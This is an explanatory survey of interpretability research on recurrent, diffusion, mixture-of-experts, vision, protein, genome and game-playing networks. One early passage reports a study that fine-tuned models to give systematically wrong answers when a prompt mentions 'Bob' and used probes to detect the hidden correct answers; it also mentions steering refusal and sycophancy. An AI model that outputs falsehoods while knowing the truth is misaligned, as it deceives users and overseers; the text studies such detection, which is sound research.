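Mamba and RWKV keep the residual stream, so methods that use only the stream might work on them unchanged. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three such methods in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

The first was steering. For each of seven behaviours, such as hallucination or refusal, they made a steering vector from pairs of multiple-choice answers in which only one answer showed the behaviour. They then added multiples of the vector to the stream. They compared a Mamba model of 2.8 billion parameters with BTLM, a transformer of 3 billion, after training both on the same chat data. At the most responsive layer, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. It had almost no effect on several behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In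 a second pair of models, with about 7 billion parameters each, RWKV responded less strongly than Llama 2 to some of the vectors but more predictably, since a larger multiple did not always produce a larger effect in Llama 2.

An RNN can also be steered through its recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed a steering vector for the state from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". They added it once, just before RWKV began a story about dogs, and the model wrote the story in French. A single addition can be enough because the state carries it forward, whereas steering through the residual stream usually means adding the vector at every token. Using both methods together helped only slightly more than using one, possibly because changing the residual stream already alters the state.

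The second method was the tuned lens, which reads a provisional next word from the middle of a network. Its simpler ancestor, the logit lens, skips the remaining layers and feeds the current vector straight into the final step that turns vectors into word scores:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

Here LayerNorm is the rescaling step and $W_U$ holds the learned code for each output word. The tuned lens first applies a small learned correction, $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, to allow for differences in how layers represent information. On three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model, it predicted the next word better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers, the lens mostly returned the word the model had just read. This happened because these Mamba models use the same table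 of codes for input and output words. A vector that has barely changed since the input therefore decodes to the input word, whether or not the model is recurrent.

In the third test, on hidden knowledge, the researchers fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven tasks to give correct answers when the prompt mentioned Alice and systematically wrong ones when it mentioned Bob. They then trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and applied them to hard questions with Bob. If the probes still found the correct answer, the model must have kept information about it while outputting something else. The scores below are averages over the tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

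| Probe | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference of averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |

For a fourth probe, a logistic regression on pairs of contrasting statements, the summary of results lists 0.76 for Mamba and only 0.52 for the transformer. But the transformer's scores on the separate tasks average 0.71, so the 0.52 is probably an error and Mamba's lead is small here too. The probes' accuracy also varied widely by task, from very good on sentiment to no better than chance on modular arithmetic. On hard modular questions, Mamba was only a little better than chance even with Alice in the prompt, so there may have been little knowledge for the probes to find.

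These experiments show that information can be read from the internal states of recurrent models, and that changing those states can control the models' behavior, though as inconsistently as steering does in transformers. Paulo and colleagues did not look for circuits, where the absence of attention heads should matter most.

### Features and a circuit in Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, did look for one, after first comparing the features of a small Mamba model with those of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. Both models had learned from the same text and split it into the same tokens. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of each model, ran a million tokens through both, and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. For every Pythia feature $i$ they then found the Mamba feature whose responses correlated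 with it best:

$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \text{corr}(u_i, v_j)$$

where $u_i$ and $v_j$ are the two lists of a million responses.

The average best correlation between Pythia and Mamba features was 0.74. For comparison, two copies of Pythia with different random starting weights scored 0.76, and two sets of SAEs trained on a single copy scored only 0.81. So most of the shortfall from a perfect 1 comes from the instability of SAEs, and changing the architecture lowers the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the random seed does. Individual neurons, by contrast, showed almost no matches between the two models. Matching features also sat at similar relative depths. A feature in layer 6 of Pythia's 12, for example, usually had its counterpart near layer 12 of Mamba's 24. A repeat with RWKV gave similar results, with slightly lower correlations.

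The agreement is less impressive for complicated features. More than 30% of Pythia's features had a Mamba counterpart with a correlation above 0.95, but the closest matches were typically features for a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Features for broader themes mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.8, and those below about 0.2 usually had no clear meaning at all. Any two models that split text in the same way have a reason to represent single tokens. An untrained network would have been a useful baseline here too, but Wang and colleagues did not include one. (Whether features and circuits recur across networks in general, the hypothesis of universality, is a larger question than this comparison can settle.)

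Mamba can also continue repeated sequences, predicting B after A B … A. To find out how, the researchers replaced internal values with values from a run with another token in place of B, and let the change reach the output only along chosen paths. They then measured how much B's logit fell. The logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

Patching the state of layer 17 just before the second A lowered the score by 8 to 10 points, whether the two A's were 8 or 128 tokens apart. Patching any other layer lowered it by no more than about 2. Patching the state's input at different positions showed when the information about B had entered that state. At the token immediately after B, this lowered the score by at least 9 points, and at nearby positions it did almost nothing. The input came from Mamba's convolution, which blends each position with the three before it. The convolution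 had combined A and B, so the state received them as a pair. When A comes up again, the model can use the stored pair to produce B.

A transformer does the same job with its two-head circuit. Both models store a pair and look it up by its first member, but they use entirely different parts. The timing also differs. Mamba could store the pair when it reaches B, because its convolution already covers both A and B, but it does so one token later. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in early work on another task, in which the model works out who received an object, and they have no explanation for it.

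So an account of one mechanism was possible even without attention heads, and this is the highest grade that these studies reach for any recurrent model. The account is still an outline, because the patches show where the pair enters the state and which layer holds it, but not how the state keeps many pairs apart or how the model picks out the right one at the second A. The comparison with the transformer is also only qualitative, since nobody measured how much of each model's behaviour its circuit explains.

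Some experimental language models also carry their reasoning forward in hidden vectors, feeding an internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing out intermediate steps in words. A researcher could still probe or steer such a vector, but the results would be harder to check because there is no written step to compare with a feature's label and no next word for a lens to predict. One vector might also combine several possible next steps. These points are inferred only from what the tools require, and establishing any of the four grades for these models would take experiments on them.

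### Models that fill in blanks

A diffusion language model starts from a row of blanks. It predicts every missing token at once, keeps some of the predictions, blanks out the rest, and repeats this until the text is complete. The network can look much like a transformer, with a residual stream and attention, but its attention runs in both directions, so later words affect earlier ones.

In an ordinary transformer, later tokens can't change the activations at an earlier token. A diffusion language model computes new activations for each position at every step, and the position may be blank for some of those steps. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) therefore requires choosing which of these activations to use, and steering requires choosing when and where to intervene.

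In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, with the ordinary models Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B for comparison. They blanked out a random share of each training text, then trained one kind of SAE on the blank positions and another on the visible ones. Each SAE had about 16,000 features and could use only a fixed number of them at a time. A language model then wrote labels for the features, and the researchers tested whether the labels predicted which new texts would activate them. Accuracy varied, with the label for a feature about the "Internet of Things" right for 93% of the test passages and a label about the letter "e" right for 29%.

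They also measured how much each SAE disturbed the model. They replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, let the model finish its calculation, and computed

$$\Delta L = L_{\text{with SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error on the blanks. In ordinary language models, inserting an SAE usually makes predictions worse, because the reconstruction loses information. In the early layers of both diffusion models, $\Delta L$ was sometimes negative, particularly when the SAE could use few features. The models filled in blanks better with a lossy copy of their own activations than with the originals. This effect was absent or much weaker in the ordinary models. In deeper layers, SAEs with too few features did more damage.

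Wang and colleagues count the lower error in the SAEs' favour, but it is more ambiguous for someone who wants to explain the model. A perfectly faithful reconstruction would leave the error unchanged, so an improvement means that the SAE has altered the computation. It may filter out noise that blank positions introduce, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. Either way, a low error after insertion is weaker evidence of faithfulness in a diffusion model than it might seem.

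To steer Dream, the researchers added a feature's direction at each of 30 denoising steps. They scored steering by adding the increase in the intended concept to 0.3 times the improvement in fluency, which is usually negative because steering tends to make text less fluent. At the deepest layer they tested, the better of Dream's two SAEs scored 0.38 and Qwen's scored −0.02. At one layer in the middle of the network, Qwen scored slightly higher, 0.14 to 0.11. Dream's advantage near the end may come partly from repeated steering. The researchers used the same range of strengths for both kinds of model, but a diffusion model revises the whole text 30 times with the vector added, while an ordinary model generates each word once.

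SAE features can also show what happens to a position over time. Wang and colleagues had Dream answer 800 school mathematics problems, filling in one token at each of 128 steps. When it filled the blanks in random order, it got 8% right. When it started with the tokens it could predict most confidently, it got 56% or 59%, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. To follow the activations, they took the strongest features at a position in two consecutive steps, $A$ and $B$, and computed the overlap

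$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In random order, the features changed little from step to step. In the confidence-based orders, they changed considerably while the position was still blank, then settled. In deep layers, they kept changing even after the token was fixed, which could not happen in a model that attends only to earlier tokens. The more accurate orders had more early change, but this is a correlation among three orders, and the researchers did not test whether altering the features changed accuracy.

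*DLM-Scope* therefore takes diffusion language models as far as causal control. It traces no circuit, and one would have to extend over denoising steps as well as layers. (SAEs have also given researchers control over concepts in diffusion models that produce images.)

### Models that choose their own components

A mixture-of-experts model is usually a transformer in which each MLP has been split into many smaller networks, the experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and runs only the best few. If $x$ is the token's current vector, $E_i$ is expert $i$ and $T$ is the set of experts that the router selects, the layer's output is

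$$y=\sum_{i\in T} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where the weights $g_i$ come from the router's scores. The model can thus hold a great many parameters while using only a small fraction of them on any token.

This looks like good news for interpretability. If one expert handled medicine and another handled French, the router's choices would already be a rough explanation. In practice researchers have struggled to find such tidy divisions, and Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, offer a reason. They took the 20 SAE features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, and sorted these features by meaning into about 50 groups. If each expert had a single subject, its features would all fall into one group. If they had nothing in common, they would fall into

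$$50\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{50}\right)^{20}\right)\approx 16.6$$

groups on average. The real figures were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE, closer to random than to a single subject. Each expert seems to cover a collection of narrow and mostly unrelated topics.

Lasy and colleagues suggest that training encourages unrelated topics to share an expert. Such topics rarely appear together, so they can share one without much interference. Training also usually rewards a model for spreading tokens evenly over its experts, so if a batch of text is mostly about medicine, the medical tokens have to go to many of them. In gpt-oss-20b, descriptions that list several features predicted routing better than descriptions based on which tokens an expert receives (0.49 versus 0.30), though much of the router's behaviour remains unexplained.

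Patching is harder. Suppose a late layer of the calendar network runs only its top-scoring expert. Expert P has a router score of 2.0 and adds 1 to the score for "Friday"; expert Q has a router score of 1.9 and subtracts 1. A researcher now patches an expert in an earlier layer, and as a side effect P's router score falls by $\delta$. The late layer's contribution to "Friday" changes by

$$\Delta = \begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \delta<0.1\\ -2 & \text{if } \delta>0.1\end{cases}$$

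If $\delta$ is 0.15, the patch meant to test one expert also swaps another, so the measured effect combines both changes. Running a separate patch for every component is slow, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Here the gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so the estimate misses the effect completely, even if it uses many gradients.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, measured how much expert switching matters in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, which use eight experts at a time from pools of 256 and 128. They replaced experts at up to three layers and compared the actual change in the gap between two answers' scores with an estimate from gradients and second derivatives at five points. When they forced later layers to keep their original experts, the average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.00025 in Qwen3.6 and from 0.1215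 to 0.0014 in Gemma 4. With those experts fixed, the replacements still had over 90% of their usual effect, so switching accounted for only a small part of the effects but nearly all of the error in predicting them. Taking derivatives at twenty points instead of five barely helped.

Their own method keeps the smooth estimate and adds a correction for switching:

$$\hat\Delta = \hat\Delta_{\text{smooth}} + S_{\text{free}} - S_{\text{fixed}}$$

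Both $S$ terms come from a simplified model of the network, built from recorded router scores and expert outputs. The later layers can switch experts in $S_{\text{free}}$ but not in $S_{\text{fixed}}$, so the difference estimates what the switches contribute. Using this difference reduced the error by 60–63% on three sets of questions for Qwen3.6 and by 22–47% for Gemma 4. Out of 32 combinations of replacements in Qwen3.6, it also identified an average of 79% of the five with the largest effects, compared with 63% for the older estimate. For now, the method takes more computation than running the patches, and Xu and colleagues tested it only on multiple-choice questions.

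The alternative is to keep the routing fixed and answer a narrower question. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, did this for facts such as the location of Virginia State Route 33. They added noise to the name of the road, which reduced the gap between the model's score for "Virginia" and its score for a wrong answer, "Milan". Then they restored some of the activations from the undisturbed run at the last word and measured how much of the gap returned.

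In a Qwen3 model with 128 experts per layer, restoring the whole expert block of layer 44 brought back 0.90 points of the lead on average, and restoring only the contribution of expert 69 brought back 0.46. Restoring the other experts active on the same facts brought back much less on average, and inserting expert 69's contribution from a different fact did not help at all. But in Mixtral, which picks two of eight experts, the single expert that the researchers selected did worse than the other active one, and only the pair that the router had chosen stood out from other possible pairs. An important layer in a mixture-of-experts model therefore does not always contain one important expert.

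Lu and colleagues kept the routing unchanged, so their results show what an expert contributes once the router has chosen it, but not what the model would do if that expert were missing and the router sent the token elsewhere. The second question matters more to anyone who plans to remove a fact by deleting an expert.

Researchers can also steer a model through its router. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) describes a gentle method, which adjusts a chosen expert's score, and a forceful one, which makes that score the highest or lowest of all so that the expert is certain to run or not to run. Even the forceful method typically fixes only one or two of the four or eight experts that process a token, and the router still picks the rest. Mixture-of-experts models reach the grade of causal control because researchers can intervene on experts and their outputs. This work comes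 closest to finding a mechanism with Expert 69, but Lu and colleagues do not claim to know how that expert helps turn a road's name into a state's name.

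## Have networks outside language been interpreted?

Anyone can check the label a researcher gives a language model's feature by reading the texts that activate the feature. A protein model works on strings of amino acids, which almost nobody can read that way, and a feature in an image model may respond to a texture that has no name. Researchers who study networks outside language need other ways to find out what the parts mean.

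Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches to interpreting a network. Researchers can start from a list of human concepts and look for the parts of the network that match them, or they can take the network apart and try to work out what each part does. Researchers who start from human concepts can miss how the network solves a task. Image models tend to recognise elephants by skin texture rather than shape, and some have identified fish by the fingers of the people holding them, which nobody would have listed as a concept for recognising fish.

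### Image classifiers

An image classifier takes in a grid of pixels and outputs a score for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "church" or "rabbit". Researchers studied the insides of these networks before today's language models existed. In 2014, according to Barez and colleagues, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus visualised what the layers of the classifier AlexNet responded to. Early layers detected edges, and deeper ones more complicated patterns. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues began the Circuits programme, which tried to explain how each layer builds its features from those of the layer before.

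The best-known result of that programme concerns curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small grids of weights at every position in the image. A curve detector is a neuron that responds to curves at one orientation. If a researcher rotates the curve, the neuron's activation falls and another neuron, tuned to the new angle, becomes active. This happens because each detector uses its weights to add up the activations of line detectors whose lines lie along its curve and subtract those of line detectors that point the wrong way. The researchers also wrote such weights by hand, and the handmade detectors responded to curves much as the learned ones did.

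This explains one mechanism, but it covers only a small family of neurons in a large network. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that the Circuits researchers also found some families of neurons, produced by the same circuits, in networks of other designs.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines three of them: a standard classifier, CLIP (which learned to match images with captions) and DINOv2. The researchers trained an SAE at every layer and rated samples of SAE features and single neurons without knowing which was which. They found the features easier to interpret, and so did 16 volunteers from outside the field. They then labelled about 6,600 features by hand. One early layer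 again contained curve detectors, each tuned to its own angle and together covering every angle.

Other features were harder to describe. In the middle layers, some seemed to represent the gap between two objects, or a vanishing point. An early feature detected L-shaped corners, but only when they lined up with the patch grid. A researcher who labelled it "corner" would wrongly expect it to respond to a corner split between two patches.

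To find circuits, the researchers described each layer's residual stream in terms of its SAE features and estimated from gradients how strongly each feature affected those in the next layer. For a given image and class, they kept the most influential features and set the rest to their median values. They scored the circuit's faithfulness as

$$F(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(G)-m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m$ is the score of the class relative to the average class, $C$ is the circuit, $G$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the empty circuit. On 1,500 images, and averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness was 94% for the standard classifier, 85% for DINOv2 and 82% for CLIP. Random sets of features scored between 27% and 30%. Much of the advantage came from a correction for noisy gradients, without which the same method scored between 52% and 74%.

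Two other tests were less favourable. Removing the circuit eliminated almost all of the class score, but removing random features eliminated 78–90% of it, so this test hardly distinguishes a good circuit from an arbitrary one. The researchers also disabled the circuit's features at one layer, which reduced the activation of its features in later layers by about 54% on average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. Features outside the circuit probably supply much of the remaining activation.

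The circuits also leave out attention, so they don't show how information travels between patches. The researchers averaged each feature over all the patches, which keeps the diagrams small enough to read but discards where in the image each feature was active. Even with this incomplete picture of the mechanism, they could edit circuits by hand to make classifiers rely less on misleading cues.

*Cross-Model Circuit Discovery*, by Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues, examined how much of such a circuit two vision models share. It built on *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), which trained a single SAE on the activations of several models at once, giving them a shared dictionary of features. The later paper extended this from single layers to whole circuits by training cross-layer transcoders jointly on pairs of large vision models. These are relatives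 of the SAE whose features predict what later layers will compute. After the circuit for each class was pruned, a few hundred shared features per pair were enough to keep 89–98% of the full circuit's accuracy in both models. Hundreds of other features existed in both models but mattered to the circuit of only one.

The percentage is relative to the full circuit, which may itself be less accurate than the original model. If a model classifies 85% of images correctly and its full circuit 70%, keeping 95% of the circuit's accuracy would mean classifying 66.5% correctly, whereas keeping 95% of the model's accuracy would mean about 81%. Training one dictionary on two models also makes it more likely to find features they have in common. The best evidence that the models use these shared features comes from what Thasarathan and colleagues call model surgery, in which they used the features to transfer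 a class from one model to another without further training the receiving model. That would be hard to do if the features were merely active at the same times in both models.

### Image diffusion models

The networks that generate images from text prompts have no single moment of decision that a circuit could explain. Training teaches a diffusion model to undo the addition of noise,

$$x_t = x_0+\sigma_t\,\varepsilon$$

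where $x_0$ is a real picture, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the amount. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and removes a little at each step until it reaches $t=0$. As with diffusion language models, a researcher has to choose a step as well as a layer.

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 1.4 for 50 steps and trained separate SAEs for the beginning, middle and end of the process. At the network's narrowest point, the picture is an 8-by-8 grid with 1,280 numbers in each cell. Each SAE uses at most 10 or 20 features from a dictionary of 5,120 to describe what one block of the network adds to a cell.

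To label the features, the researchers generated images from 40,000 prompts and had other vision models outline and name the objects in them. They labeled a feature "dog" if the area where it was active matched the areas outlined as dogs with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. IoU is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together.

Using these labels, they predicted where objects would appear in pictures from 5,000 new prompts. At the first step, the model's provisional picture shows nothing recognisable, yet the predicted regions already matched the final objects with an IoU of about 0.26. For two regions of equal size, this means that they share about 41% of their area. Two regions that each covered a random quarter of the picture would score about 0.14. Always guessing the middle of the picture, without using the activations, could probably score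 higher than that too, because objects tend to be near the middle. By the halfway point, the predictions had almost stopped improving.

To test whether these features help to produce the layout, Tinaz and colleagues tried to force an object into one quarter of the picture by changing what the block added at each grid position:

$$\tilde\Delta_{ij}=\begin{cases}\Delta_{ij}+\beta\sum_c f_c & \text{inside the chosen quarter}\\[2pt] \Delta_{ij}-\sum_c f_c & \text{elsewhere}\end{cases}$$

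Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the block's original contribution, the $f_c$ are the directions of all features with that object in their labels, and $\beta$ is the strength of the push. The tests covered ten objects, including a dog, a banana and a door. In a separate experiment, they pushed the whole picture towards a style or setting, such as a cartoon look or a beach, and counted a success whenever the new picture was closer to the target than the original was, as measured by CLIP.

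| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter (chance: 25%) | Closer to the target style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% |
| Middle | 35% | 93% |
| Final | 23% | 78% |

The layout results are good causal evidence, and they agree with the predictions. A researcher can move objects early in the process, but their positions are nearly fixed by the middle. One middle-stage edit turned a teacup into a book instead of moving the book that already filled most of the scene. The comparison between stages is not quite even, because the edits had a strength of 4,000 early and 400 in the middle. But the middle-stage edits were already distorting the pictures, so stronger ones might only have done more damage.

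The style figures are weaker than they look, because any rise in the CLIP score counts as a success, however small. An edit with no meaningful effect might therefore count as a success about half the time. In the middle stage, the average score rose only from 0.199 to 0.220. The sample pictures are more persuasive. In them, middle-stage edits changed the style and left the objects in place, while early edits rearranged the scene without giving it the intended style.

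This amounts to causal control, but it is imprecise. The SAEs account for 36% to 78% of the variance in the activations, depending on the block and the step. Some features activate only in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows, and Tinaz and colleagues suspect these are by-products of SAE training. They also had to intervene very strongly early in generation, probably because Stable Diffusion has connections that carry information around the block they were editing. Nobody has yet explained how the network chooses a layout from the noise and the prompt.

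### Proteins and genomes

Networks trained on biological data have an advantage over image networks, because biologists have spent decades cataloguing what parts of proteins and genomes do. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in amino acids hidden during training. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small, 8-million-parameter version of one such model, ESM-2. The SAEs expanded the 320 neurons in each of its six layers into 10,240 features.

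They compared these features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database in which experts have marked binding sites, structural motifs and other regions on known proteins. The comparison needed some care. A region, or domain, can be hundreds of amino acids long, while a feature may respond to only a few of them. One feature responds to two particular positions in a family of enzymes, the tyrosine recombinases. It never responds anywhere else, so its precision (the share of its activations that are correct) is 1. But it misses most of each domain, so its recall (the share of the labelled amino acids that it finds) is only 0.011. The usual combined score,

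$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

would be about 0.02, although the feature identifies every one of these enzymes in the test set. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere in it. This raises the recall to 1, and the score with it.

With millions of possible pairs of features and concepts, some would match by luck. To guard against this, the researchers found matches on 25,000 proteins and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 on another 25,000. In the best layer, 2,548 features passed, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. The features covered up to 143 concepts and the neurons up to 15.

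Comparing 2,548 features with 46 neurons exaggerates the difference, because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. These counts represent at most a quarter of the features and about a seventh of the neurons. The wider range of concepts is better evidence that single neurons mix several properties together.

As a baseline, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated the whole procedure, including training the SAEs. Hundreds of the resulting features matched individual amino acids, but none matched any other biological concept. The features for binding sites and structural motifs therefore depend on what ESM-2 learned, unlike those for single amino acids.

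Some apparent errors turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature that marks a motif called the Nudix box was strongly active on a protein that Swiss-Prot did not list as having one. Another database, InterPro, confirmed that the motif was there. This is a stronger test than matching known labels, because the feature identified a motif that was missing from the researchers' labels.

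But the Swiss-Prot concepts label fewer than 20% of the features. For a sample of 1,200 features, the researchers asked the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write descriptions and then predict from them how strongly new proteins would activate each feature. The median correlation with the actual activations was 0.72, so many features without a database label are probably regular enough to describe. The descriptions still need checking in a laboratory.

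The causal evidence is much narrower. Collagen-like proteins have a glycine, the smallest amino acid, at every third position, and three of the SAE's features respond to this spacing. Simon and Zou gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later. When they raised any of the three features at the visible glycine alone, the model gave a higher probability that the hidden amino acid was also glycine. Raising features that respond to glycine in general affected only the position where they were raised. This shows that the model uses the spacing, but it is a single simple pattern. For the thousands of features that match enzymes and binding sites, the study shows that information can be read from the model, but not that the model uses it.

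Researchers have found biological structure in the attention heads of protein models. According to *From conservation scores to language models*, a review of methods for interpreting genetic variants, up to 63% of a head's strongest attention links join amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. According to the same review, such a correlation doesn't prove that the model relies on the protein's shape to make its predictions.

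Protein researchers have since applied SAEs more widely. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used SAE features to suggest hypotheses about biological mechanisms. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* extends the method to the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 that the structure predictor ESMFold depends on. That matters because the small model that Simon and Zou studied can't predict how a protein folds, the ability that first made people curious about these networks.

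Evo 2 is a similar model for DNA, trained to predict the next base, or letter, in genomes from all domains of life. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports internal representations of the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of genes, the places where regulatory proteins attach, and prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into a bacterium's DNA. The company Goodfire trained the SAE on layer 26 of the model, and its *Interpreting Evo 2* describes checking many of the SAE's features on a large scale against standard biological annotations. To match features to concepts, the team looked for features that were active more often in stretches of DNA containing a given concept than elsewhere. The *Evo Mechanistic Interpretability Visualizer*, a public tool from Arc Institute, which led the project, ranks features by their $F_1$ scores on a set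 of 100 bacterial genomes and reports that many scores are very high.

The prophage feature is one of the few in this area that an outside group has tested. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, applied it to every genome in its test set. In some genomes the feature was active almost only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active mainly outside them. After an algorithm grouped its activations into regions, the average correlation with the true labels was 0.636, where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. An ordinary neural-network classifier built on Evo 2 scored 0.680.

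That is respectable for a feature that emerged without any labelled prophages, but a biologist who only wanted to find prophages would use the classifier. The feature's label also seems too narrow. Evo 2's developers found that it also responds to short sequences that bacteria copy from attacking viruses and store in their immune systems. It still responded when they scrambled those sequences, which suggests that it partly detects where viral material usually sits, as well as the material itself.

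### Games and plans

Game-playing networks allow a different check, because the rules determine whether a move is legal and who has won. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, so it could have learned ideas that no human player has had. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from inferior ones. They kept the directions that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples, a sign that the idea might be teachable, and showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated them. The grandmasters then did better on new positions of the same kind.

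The researchers tested whether an extracted concept could teach people something, whereas most studies only compare concepts with labels that people already have. Four players are too few to show how large the benefit is, and some of the improvement may have come from practising on such positions. The experiment also did not test the network's use of the concept, so it is hard to place above the grade of reading information.

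In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would later push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route that the researchers could read before the network carried it out. They could also make the network follow a different plan by adding the probes' directions to its activations to mark out another route.

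Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a network of the same kind. Particular groups of activations represent the planned moves in each direction, and some of the convolutional weights extend a path square by square, forwards and backwards. The mechanism resembles a hand-written search algorithm, although nobody programmed one into the network.

### Which networks get reported

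With results from images, proteins, genomes and games, the weak claim looks safe: in each area, researchers have found something to read. But these are the cases that people chose to study and publish. Suppose that a share $p$ of all attempts to interpret a network succeed, and that researchers publish a share $a$ of the successes and $b$ of the failures. Then the share of successes among published attempts is

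$$\frac{p\,a}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}$$

If 40% of attempts succeed, and researchers publish 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, 86% of published attempts will be successes. These figures are invented, since nobody knows how many attempts go unpublished, but they show how most published attempts could be successes even if the method usually fails.

Selection happens within studies too. Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs for each layer of ESM-2 and kept the one whose features best matched the known concepts. For the scrambled network, they tried only six settings per layer. That difference is unlikely to explain a result of zero, but selecting SAEs this way favours those that agree with Swiss-Prot over ones that might describe the model better in other ways. Tinaz and colleagues excluded any object that their labelling software couldn't find in the finished picture. This makes sense for measuring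 layout, but it means the score ignores cases where the model left out something the prompt asked for.

These areas are also unusually convenient to study. Swiss-Prot supplies thousands of expert labels, software can outline the objects in a photograph, and a Sokoban puzzle has a small number of squares and legal moves. A network that forecasts electricity demand or detects faults from an engine's vibrations may have no comparable set of labels. A researcher could train an SAE on it just as easily but have no good way to tell whether a feature means anything. Labels might be just as scarce for a robot-control network, but researchers could fairly easily test a feature's causal effect by changing it in a simulator and checking whether the arm moves differently. In tables of data, the inputs already have names, but Rudin's readable models often predict as well as a network, so there is less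 reason to interpret one.

Known concepts make labels easier to check, but matching features to them can't identify concepts that people don't yet know. Sharkey and colleagues point out that a network which outperforms scientists' tools probably represents something unknown to people. If ESM-2 does, the features involved may be among the 80% or more that no Swiss-Prot concept describes, but the matching procedure can't distinguish them from features that mean nothing.

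## Do findings carry over from one model to another?

Someone studying an engine-fault detector has no catalogue of labels to check its features against, so reusing findings about another network would help a lot. It would also help people who study language models, because developers keep releasing new models and researchers usually rebuild their probes and steering vectors from scratch for each one. How much they can reuse depends on what the models have in common.

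### What two models can share

Suppose a researcher has two copies of the calendar network that started training from different random weights. The weakest claim about them is that the same method works on both. For example, the researcher trains a separate weekday probe on each copy, and both probes succeed. Both could succeed even if one copy arranges the days around a circle and the other gives each day a separate direction.

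A stronger claim is that the copies have learned similar features. If both arrange the days around a circle, someone who has found the circle in one copy knows what to look for in the other. But the copies could still use their circles differently, since one might add angles while the other uses the angles only to look up a stored answer.

To run the same algorithm, the copies must hold corresponding quantities and also combine them in the same steps. Only then could the researcher explain one copy and apply the explanation to the other. (The Mamba model and the transformer that Wang and colleagues compared had many similar features but used different parts to continue a repeated sequence.)

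The universality hypothesis combines the two stronger claims. It holds that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits.

### One algorithm with many variants

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) tested the universality hypothesis on networks small enough to analyze completely. They distinguished two versions. Under strong universality, all models trained in similar ways learn the same features and circuits. Under weak universality, models follow common principles, but the details of each are somewhat arbitrary.

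Their networks learned to combine the elements of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always amounts to a third operation in the set. Moving forward by some number of weekdays is an example. So is reordering five objects, which can be done in 120 ways. The researchers found that the networks turned each operation $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, with the matrices arranged so that $\rho(a)\rho(b)=\rho(ab)$. To score each possible answer $c$, the networks then computed

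$$\text{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer. For weekdays, the matrices are rotations and the score becomes

$$2\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi m\,(a+b-c)}{7}\right)$$

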